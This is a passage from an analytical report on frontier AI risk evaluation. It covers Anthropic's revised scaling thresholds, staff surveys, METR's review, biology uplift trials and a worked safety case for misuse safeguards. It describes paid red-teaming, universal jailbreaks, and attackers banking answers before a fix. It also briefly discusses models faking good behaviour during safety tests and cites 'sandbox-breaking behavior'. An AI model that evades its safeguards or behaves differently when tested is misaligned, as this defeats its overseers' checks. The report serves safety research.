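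Anthropic also changed the thresholds themselves. The new policy has none for radiological or nuclear weapons, or for cyber operations, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. For AI research, the threshold is now AI that compresses two years of progress into one, which is much higher than the threshold Anthropic had struggled to rule out for Opus 4.6. The inability claim therefore moved to a higher threshold without Anthropic ever finding that a model had crossed the old one. In late May, the company also revised the threshold for novel weapons, "to better track the threat model of concern", and in June it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross it. That judgment is not directly comparable with the one on Mythos Preview in April.

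Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause development drew the most criticism. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rewrite, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). First, biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, so the thresholds made poor red lines for winning public agreement or joint action. Second, Anthropic faced competition in a political climate that favoured growth over regulation. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, argued that if one company stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*,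 a personal defence of the change, Karnofsky (2026) adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

Critics reply that people had relied on the promise. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The critic thezvi objects that the new version has no requirement a model must meet before release, and that a company that judges its own safety argument can always find one that convinces it. He also takes up another critic's point that a developer shows self-governance is failing when it cannot trust its own measurements of the capabilities that should trigger a pause.

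Anthropic's first reason for the rewrite, that tests had become ambiguous, justifies less of it than the second, competition. The old policy already had a rule for ambiguous tests, which was to apply the stronger protections until the company could show that a model did not need them. That rule had worked for Opus 4. At the next level, it might have forced Anthropic to pause because the company could not build the required protections, and only the argument from competition explains why Anthropic would not accept that pause.

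### A threshold met by expectation

Later in 2026, Anthropic declared the new AI research threshold met before any of its models had demonstrably met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the definition. A year must bring as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold also applies if Anthropic merely expects such a doubling. (A model that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost would meet it as well.)

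In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi disputes this judgment, citing an estimated factor of 1.88 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Analysts refitted the trend 100 times, and 32 of the fits gave a factor of two or more. On those figures, an evaluator who tolerates only a 5 per cent chance of wrongly ruling out a doubling could not rule one out. The figures also don't prove that Anthropic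 crossed the threshold, because the central estimate is below two and the share due to AI is a separate question.

The next day, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that this does not contradict the system card, which covers only one model. It is reasonable to count expectations because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof will decide late. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards.

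Outsiders cannot check the expectation, however, because Anthropic's forecasts for future models are among the material it redacted from METR's assessment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details would help others go faster.

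Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. Its policy includes plans to record critical development work and search the records for threats from staff or AI systems. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace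 the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The November pause shows that it will sometimes do so, but outsiders can rely less on a voluntary pause than on a pledge to stop under stated conditions.

### What precaution leaves unmeasured

Applying protections before anyone has proved a danger is sensible when the possible harm is catastrophic and the protections impose comparatively little burden. Anthropic found that the closer a model gets to a capability threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it, so a developer who waited for proof could leave a dangerous model unprotected for months.

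Once the protections are in place, a developer treats a model that might have a dangerous capability the same as one that does, so it has less reason to run tests that would distinguish them. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would continue to evaluate Opus 4 and might remove the protections. By early 2026, according to thezvi's account of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the policy called for ASL-3 protections on essentially all future models. In his reading, Anthropic also no longer checks whether models can act autonomously, because it now assumes that they can. Both assumptions are cautious, but they don't establish how dangerous the models are.

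Whether the model is really dangerous still matters, because safeguards sometimes fail. If an attacker gets past them, the expected harm at a 20 per cent chance that the model could really help build a weapon is less than a quarter of what it would be at 90 per cent. The answer also matters to legitimate users. Anthropic sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 to the general public as Claude Fable 5.2, with filters that block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the danger is small, those filters block a lot of legitimate research for little benefit. A company that stops trying to prove the danger will also find it harder to persuade governments or competitors to act, which was one of Anthropic's complaints about its thresholds.

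Developers seem more likely to keep measuring when the result would change what they do. OpenAI already treated its models as High in cyber, so the open question for Astra was whether the stricter Critical level applied, and OpenAI reached an answer in 25 days. By contrast, the news site gentic.news points out that Anthropic introduced protective measures for Mythos 5 at CB-2 even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. The site argues that gaps in measurement bias such verdicts towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels. A developer could then report that a model had reached a warning level, even if the evidence was too weak to show that it had crossed the threshold.

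## Staff surveys and human trials as replacements for saturated tests

When automated tests become saturated, developers can ask staff who use a model what it could do, or run a trial that compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Anthropic has relied on staff opinion to assess capabilities in AI research and on trials to assess them in biology.

### Sixteen opinions on Claude Opus 4.6

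Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives an example of the saturated tests that led the company to rely on its staff survey. The task was to speed up low-level code, and a 300-fold speedup represents about 40 hours of expert work. The model reached a 427-fold speedup with experimental scaffolding, more than double its best result with standard scaffolding.

Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether they thought it more than 50 per cent likely that, with better scaffolding and tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time the company included people from general research and infrastructure roles. It set no cutoff in advance, and said only that it would expect many positive answers across most teams if the model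 had crossed the threshold.

Eleven people said that such a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Several of the last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, for example that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as none out of 16.

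The staff also said the model had poor "taste" in choosing simple solutions, lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise a plan when new information arrived. Some said it could finish a junior researcher's week-long task in under a day with some guidance. Their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent.

In its February risk report, Anthropic used this survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research of any kind was "very low". It reasoned that a model that cannot replace an entry-level researcher cannot fully automate AI research, and it treats AI research as an early proxy for other fields.

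### METR's review

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds the evidence for that inference inadequate. Its most damaging objection is that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent and someone who put it at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40 per cent, the survey would have shown them agreeing unanimously that the model fell short.

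The survey's wording was also slanted. Anthropic titled the survey with the safety level at stake, and a label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied danger. METR considered both problems minor. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these people hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But selective follow-up matters even without pressure. If all five people who gave worrying answers had misread the question or changed their minds, some of the other eleven might have done so too, and Anthropic did not report checking whether they had.

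One of the five never directly answered the clarified question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been fifteen answers below 50 per cent and one missing. METR prepared two versions of its review, one based on the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the error. In its post introducing them, METR (2026) told readers to go by the first.

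The 16 negative answers are compatible with up to about 17 per cent of staff disagreeing, by the bound for zero successes. Asking 160 people would shrink that figure, but would only measure staff beliefs more precisely. METR doubts that those beliefs are accurate, because its own randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers made it sceptical of people's judgements of such effects. It was especially sceptical of guesses about what better tools could get out of a model the respondent had barely used.

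METR also found gaps in Anthropic's reasoning from the survey results. Progress might speed up dramatically without AI replacing anyone, since AI could carry out every experiment while people only chose the direction of research. Anthropic also gave no argument for its assumption that AI research would be automated before AI developed other dangerous capabilities, such as in biology.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. That agreement does little to support the survey. Much of the outside evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have supported the decision to release it.

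METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, an internal review of the risk report and some results from monitoring the pace of research. The official review began on 6 March and METR published it on 8 May, about three months after the model's release. Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto publication. It removed nothing, and it allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been easy to notice. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact reviews but not veto them. The publication of such a critical review is some evidence that the veto power did not soften it, but readers can see only the reviews that a company allows to be published.

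The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can also request an external review of a risk report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

### From replacing researchers to speeding them up

By August, Anthropic was asking how much faster AI made its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products, and that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. Asking about speedup addresses METR's point that a model can accelerate research without replacing anyone, but speedup is harder to measure because nobody can observe how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI.

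Anthropic cannot simply use staff members' estimates of their own output to judge whether it has reached its threshold, because the threshold concerns the pace of progress. According to gentic.news, the company polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated about four times their normal output with Claude Mythos Preview. That is more than double the company's August estimate for research as a whole. Both figures could be right, since a researcher who writes four times as much code may still wait just as long for experiments to finish.

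The same account describes a more direct test of judgement, which staff had found lacking in Opus 4.6. Models were given real research sessions and chose the next step. The best model's choice was better than the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

### How a randomised uplift trial works

The worry with biological weapons is that a model could help an attacker, and researchers can measure that help by experiment. They recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about and randomly assign them to a control group with internet access or a group with both the internet and the model. Random assignment should make the groups similar in talent and motivation, so a difference in results too large to be chance can be attributed to the model. If participants could choose their group, the most motivated might pick the model and do better for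 that reason. Graders should not know which group a participant belongs to.

Researchers often report a trial's result as a risk ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and 2 means it doubled the chance of success. A trial measures uplift directly, at least on the task participants attempt, whereas researchers have to infer uplift from a benchmark score.

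*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, then split them into groups at random. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

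The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Most of the other measures suggested some benefit from AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. They also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than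 the outcome they had registered in advance.

### How much uplift the null result leaves open

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, far more than actually did. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

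A rough calculation shows how much the result should change a reviewer's view. Nine people completed the core tasks, and the two groups were almost the same size. If AI made no difference, each of the nine was equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four came from the AI group is $\binom{9}{4}(1/2)^9$, or 25 per cent. If AI doubled the chance of success, each was twice as likely to come from the AI group, and the chance of exactly four is $\binom{9}{4}(2/3)^4(1/3)^5$, or 10 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a doubling to no effect, using the unrounded chances, is about 0.42. In the last column of the table, a reviewer starts at even odds between the stated effect and no effect.

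| Assumed effect of AI on the chance of success | Chance of exactly 4 of 9 in the AI group | Likelihood ratio against no effect | Probability of this effect after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 18% | 0.73 | 42% |
| 2 times | 10% | 0.42 | 29% |
| 3 times | 4% | 0.16 | 14% |

The trial is decent evidence against a tripling of the success rate but weak evidence against any smaller increase. A doubling would matter, because if 1,000 people tried, it would mean 132 successes instead of the 66 expected at the internet group's rate.

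The usual standard for reporting trials is misleading in a safety case. Researchers testing a new drug assume that it does nothing until the data show otherwise, which protects patients from useless drugs. In a safety case, the serious mistake is to miss a real effect, so the developer should assume that the model gives dangerous uplift and ask whether the data rule that out, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do for capability tests. By that standard, the result should be judged by the top of the interval, 2.62, rather than by the lack of a significant difference.

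The result is also hard to apply to later models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. In the molecular cloning task, the models frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents, errors that newer models might not make. Users may also get better at using the models, as forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They also excluded acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so the completion rates are weak evidence of how many novices could manage a whole project.

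Trial results that show danger stay relevant longer than results that suggest safety. If a trial had found large uplift from a 2025 model, a stronger successor would very likely provide it too. A finding of no uplift applies only to the model that participants used, and it becomes less informative with every release.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked for up to 13 hours on computer-based biology problems with models from the same period, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. AI gave them substantial uplift, and they surpassed experts on several benchmarks. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting everything out of them. The gains may have been large on computers but small in the laboratory because the physical work is the hard part, or because the laboratory trial was too small to detect what the models contributed.

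### The developers' own trials

Developers' trials usually stop at written plans, which are faster and safer to study. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had a version of the model without safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The average score was 63 per cent with Opus 4 and 25 per cent without it, a ratio of 2.53, which was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the level of concern. Every plan contained critical failures.

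The score with Opus 4 had a margin of 13 points either way. If that margin describes the uncertainty in the average, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, even if the control group's score was exact. Anthropic's level of concern, 2.8, lies inside that range, so the company had reason not to treat 2.53 as a pass. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, the ratio was 1.70. Anthropic's 2.8 is a ratio of marks for written work, while Hong and colleagues' upper limit of 2.62 is a ratio of people who succeeded, so comparing the two numbers does not show that the laboratory trial ruled out dangerous uplift.

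Anthropic did not repeat this trial for Opus 4.6, which already had ASL-3 protections. It focused on whether the model could help experts, the concern at the next threshold. In one trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to write reports on new biological methods. Anthropic had specified in advance that the model would fail only if the difference between groups was significant and some participants fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high as the group without it. The model still passed, because graders judged no plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

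Another trial asked experts to write a detailed virology protocol. Those using Opus 4.6 had three days and made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Those using Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6, while those using Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4. Groups with more time made fewer errors, so the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 does not show that Opus 4.6 was less helpful.

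After consulting experts, Anthropic also lowered the pass mark from an average of 4.5 critical errors to 1.8, on the grounds that this better reflected the difficulty of turning a protocol into physical work. In earlier rounds, an average below 4.5 would have been an important warning. Opus 4.6 was above both figures, so the change did not affect its result. However, a future model whose users averaged three errors would now pass, although it would have triggered the earlier warning.

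Amazon's trial is much larger. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people without specialist expertise to write plans in four weapon domains, some with an unnamed pre-release model and some with only the internet. Another group planned without the model and then revised with it, so the researchers could measure how much the model helped with existing plans as well as new ones. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

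The model gave material uplift in one domain, which was not biology. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. These conditions guard well against false alarms but less well against missed uplift, since a model that helped people write plans but not revise them would not meet them. This probably made little difference in biology, because the model helped less there than in any other domain.

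After further training and an update to its content filters, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat of the test. This second result applies to the model together with its safeguards, so it does not overturn the original finding about capability. It supports a claim that the safeguards work, but that claim also needs evidence of how well they withstand people trying to defeat them.

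### Quick opinions and slow measurements

A developer can survey its staff before a release, but human trials take much longer. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial finished in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Even Anthropic's own trials for Opus 4.6 used an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic judged comparable to the released version based on automated tests.

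Hong and colleagues' data show why opinion is a poor substitute for measurement. Before the results were known, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but the trial showed no such gap. During the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. METR worried that staff in Anthropic's survey would underrate the model, but people in this trial seem to have overrated AI's help. A developer therefore cannot correct for poor calibration by always adding a margin in the same direction.

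Some of the survey's faults are easy to fix. METR recommends letting staff give any percentage, or at least offering an answer such as "<1% chance". It also recommends neutral wording, more respondents and a record of how long each person had used the model. Developers could also score the answers afterwards. Anthropic's question had a three-month deadline, so by May 2026 the company could have checked which forecasts proved correct and given the staff who made them more weight in the next survey.

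Enlarging the trials would be expensive. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 350 people in each group, or 700 in all, to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. That is more than four times as many people as Hong and colleagues had, and each participant occupies laboratory space for eight weeks. Counting intermediate steps gets more information from each participant, and it revealed progress that did not show up in the completion rates. But a participant who gets further and still fails has not made anything, so the developer would then need evidence of how often partial progress leads to success.

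## How the argument from sufficient safeguards works

A developer that can no longer show that its model lacks a dangerous capability can make a safeguard-sufficiency argument, which concedes that the model may have the capability but holds that safeguards keep the risk acceptably low. These safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that block suspicious requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans.

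Developers test safeguards by paying people to defeat them, but it is hard to decide from the results, such as a skilled tester needing 40 hours to get past the classifiers, whether a model is safe enough to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could decide. The AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents this approach as one of several.

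### From hours of jailbreaking to a level of risk

The developer in the example has already found that its AI assistant, without safeguards, would meaningfully help novices cause large-scale harm. It therefore drops the inability argument and argues instead that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise expected harm above a threshold T, such as a number of expected deaths per year. The aim is to reduce the risk to what a less capable model would pose without safeguards.

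The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers out of the safeguarded assistant, in any order and with any wording. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). For each red-teamer, this produces a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

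Constantly banning red-teamers would waste their time, so the developer instead tells them when they would have been banned. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer counts that time as a delay for each ban. This overstates the delay if someone who has beaten the checks once can easily do it again.

An "uplift model" then converts the hours into a risk estimate. It has three main parts:

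- The **time-cost curve** gives an attacker's chance of success after a given amount of time. The developer needs one curve for attackers with no AI assistant and another for attackers with an unsafeguarded one.
- The **willingness-to-pay distribution** describes how much time different attackers will put in. The payment is in time, not money.
- The **evasion-cost curve** comes from the red team, and gives the extra time an attacker needs to get a given number of requests past the safeguards.

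The risk in any scenario is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year and $D$ is the expected damage from a success. The integral averages the chance of success after time $t$, $p(t)$, over the times that attackers are willing to spend, whose distribution is $f(t)$.

Only $p(t)$ changes from one scenario to another. For the safeguarded assistant, the developer takes the unsafeguarded curve and delays it:

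$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of requests fulfilled, $Q$ is how many requests per day an attacker would make of an unguarded assistant, and $E(r)$ is the time it takes to evade the safeguards for all of them. An attacker who makes two requests per day of an unguarded assistant needs 30 days to make 60 requests. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 90 days, the attacker needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success, and many attackers will have given up by then.

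Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. The result is the marginal risk, which is the risk that the release adds, and it must stay below T.

### An invented year of attacks

Suppose novices make 100 attempts per year. Without the model 0.1 per cent of attempts succeed, and with the unsafeguarded model 1 per cent do. The safeguards are so slow to defeat that 80 of the 100 attackers give up on the model and carry on without it, at the baseline rate. The other 20 get its full help. The expected number of successes is then

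$$80 \times 0.001 + 20 \times 0.01 = 0.28$$

Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards across most requests in a domain, and the developer takes a month to deal with it. During that month, attacks succeed at the same rate as they would without safeguards, which adds $(1.0-0.28)/12$, or 0.06.

| Scenario | Expected successes per year | Increase over no model |
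|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.10 | none |
| Model without safeguards | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Safeguards fail for one month | 0.34 | 0.24 |

If T is 0.25 extra successes per year, one such month would keep the increase within T, but two would exceed it. If the safeguards turned back 70 attackers instead of 80, the increase would be 0.27, which exceeds T even without any failure.

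The entire increase of 0.18 comes from the 20 attackers who persist. They are probably more likely to succeed than the others, because they are willing to spend more time and, in the uplift model, the chance of success rises with time spent. Suppose that, with the model's help, those 20 would succeed 3 per cent of the time and the other 80 only 0.5 per cent. The total without safeguards is still 1.0, but the total with safeguards rises to 0.68. Showing that safeguards deter 80 per cent of attackers therefore does not show that they remove 80 per cent of the added risk.

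### Correcting course within a month

Safeguards can weaken after release, when far more people are trying to bypass them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues therefore have the developer commit to three policies. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps the red team working for as long as the assistant is in service, with permission to search the internet for jailbreaks and a budget to buy them on black markets. If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed T, the developer strengthens the safeguards within one month or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

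The month is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer conservatively expects to need. Whether it is short enough depends on how quickly attackers work. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly removes all protection. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the threshold, because each attempt takes time and someone already halfway through one benefits only gradually from the jailbreak. If a jailbreak could lead to a catastrophe within days, a month would be too long, and they leave such threats as an open problem.

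In the simulation, the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. This assumption looks optimistic, since news of a working jailbreak could easily draw people in. In the invented example, if attempts doubled during the failed month, that month would add 0.14 successes instead of 0.06, and the year's increase would reach 0.32, well over the threshold.

The uplift model also assumes that attackers gain nothing from asking more than a fixed number of questions per day. But someone with a working jailbreak could ask every question they expect to have in one afternoon, save the answers, and keep using them after the developer has blocked the jailbreak. If the safeguards failed for a month, the resulting harm would then continue after that month ended.

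### The claims that carry the argument

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues set out the whole argument as a tree of claims, with the evidence for each. At five points in the tree, the only evidence they list is expert assessment.

The red team's requests have to represent what real attackers would ask. Trials in which novices attempt a task with a model could show which questions people ask it and at which stages. The developer can also keep the requests secret from the team that builds the safeguards, so that nobody tunes the safeguards to them. Some requests are too dangerous to show to red-teamers, so the developer needs milder substitutes and a reason to think the safeguards treat both alike. In the tree, only expert assessment supports the claim that the requests are representative. This claim is hardest to support where there are many routes to harm, as with malware. In such cases, the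 developer might test the easiest tasks, as in an inability argument, or those closest to innocent work.

Outsiders could check much of the evidence that red-teamers are better than real attackers. The developer hires contractors who have a record of defeating safeguards and own no shares in the company, pays them large bonuses for success, and gives them at least the resources and information a novice would have. It can also make the test easier, for example by telling red-teamers the correct answer in advance so that they know when the assistant is wrong. But the claim compares individual red-teamers with individual novices, and a novice can copy a jailbreak from a skilled hobbyist, so hiring good contractors before release is not enough.

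Most of the numbers come from the threat model, which rests largely on judgement. Human trials can inform the two time-cost curves, but evidence of how many people will try to cause a catastrophe next year, or how long they would persist, is much harder to find. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues also admit that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, such as the assumption that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. They still think a developer can make all of the assumptions conservative.

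The tree supports the claim that the developer will respond in time by citing the developer's own policies, which are only promises. Better evidence would be a record of how long the company took to fix earlier jailbreaks, or the results of practice drills, which Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues recommend holding before release.

The last claim is that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence is again the developer's commitments, along with a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Both are open to doubt. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which shows that a commitment can lapse while a model is still in service, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's classifiers or bans. To support this claim, a developer would need an independent assessment of its security that covers attackers far more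 capable than the novices in the rest of the argument.

### The inability claims that remain

A safeguards argument still depends on the model being unable to do some things. Goemans and colleagues describe a control argument as the claim that a system is not capable of causing a harm "given existing safeguards". The AI Security Institute expected arguments for more capable systems to still include some ordinary inability claims, such as that the system cannot cause harm intentionally.

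The example contains both of these claims, and its first branch adds a third, that the assistant can raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices along a single pathway. The rest of the argument depends on this claim, because the red team tests only that pathway and only has to outperform novices. The evidence for it is expert assessment of dangerous-capability tests, the kind of test that saturation undermines.

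This branch would be hard to defend for a model like Claude Mythos 5, which could help well-resourced attackers as well as novices. Its developer would need a second argument for the well-resourced attackers, with red-teamers who are better than a professional team and a distribution of the time attackers would be willing to spend, which might extend to years. Safeguards that work by exhausting people's patience will do less against an organisation that can assign staff to the problem.

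The remaining inability claims concern the model's own conduct. Red-team results are informative only if the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in service. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues argue that it will, partly because it cannot cause large-scale harm on its own and partly because language models do not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. They wrote this in 2025, and a developer would have to show it again for each new model. They also argue that a model with goals of its own would be unlikely to want to help novices with this particular harm. That reason doesn't depend on inability, so it should last longer, but it supports only the misuse argument and gives no assurance about the model's other behaviour.

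### Guesses with two decimal places

Most of the uplift model's inputs are experts' guesses, and multiplying them can produce a number that looks more exact than it is. In the invented example, the increase of 0.18 is the product of 100 attempts, the 20 per cent of attackers who persist, and the 0.9 percentage points that the model adds to their chance of success. If each figure could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the true increase could be anywhere from 0.02 to 1.4. The threshold of 0.25 is well inside that range, so the developer can't use the calculation to decide whether to release.

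Errors of that size are quite possible. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges that no objectively verifiable data links a model's benchmark score to real uplift. Because suitable experts were scarce, its human panel estimated uplift for only one kind of attack, and language models simulated the panels for the others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that specialists in AI risk may give less well-calibrated probabilities than forecasters do.

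Forecasters are not a safe substitute. Those who predicted the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial expected AI to greatly increase novices' completion rates, which are the kind of figures the time-cost curves require, but no large gain appeared.

Good interviewing helps somewhat. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a four-step procedure designed to reduce experts' overconfidence, and asks them for ranges. But the ranges express an expert's uncertainty within the model and do not cover the possibility that the model is wrong. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also warns that a fixed threshold gives companies a commercial incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

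Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues accept much of this. They call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They want developers to treat the result with caution when a safety case is very sensitive to the details. Pessimistic inputs are another remedy, but they worry that overly pessimistic estimates would "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

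The reply is a good defence of building the model but a weaker one of the claim that risk is below T. A developer cannot honestly make that claim when plausible inputs put the risk on either side of T. Relative claims are easier to defend. In the simple version of the example, safeguards remove 80 per cent of the added risk no matter how many people attack or how much damage a success would cause, so the relative claim doesn't depend on those two guesses, which are the hardest to make. But it doesn't show that the remaining 20 per cent is acceptable.

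A safeguards argument that avoids numbers still relies on guesses. Under OpenAI's policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, the company compiles a Safeguards Report that matches each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it. An internal group then decides whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group must have some view of how many people will attack and how often they will succeed, but outsiders can't challenge estimates that nobody has written down. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), it remains unsolved how to present such estimates so that they are useful and still show their uncertainty. Publishing a range, with the inputs behind each end,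 would at least let critics say which guess they reject.

### Reporting results with and without safeguards

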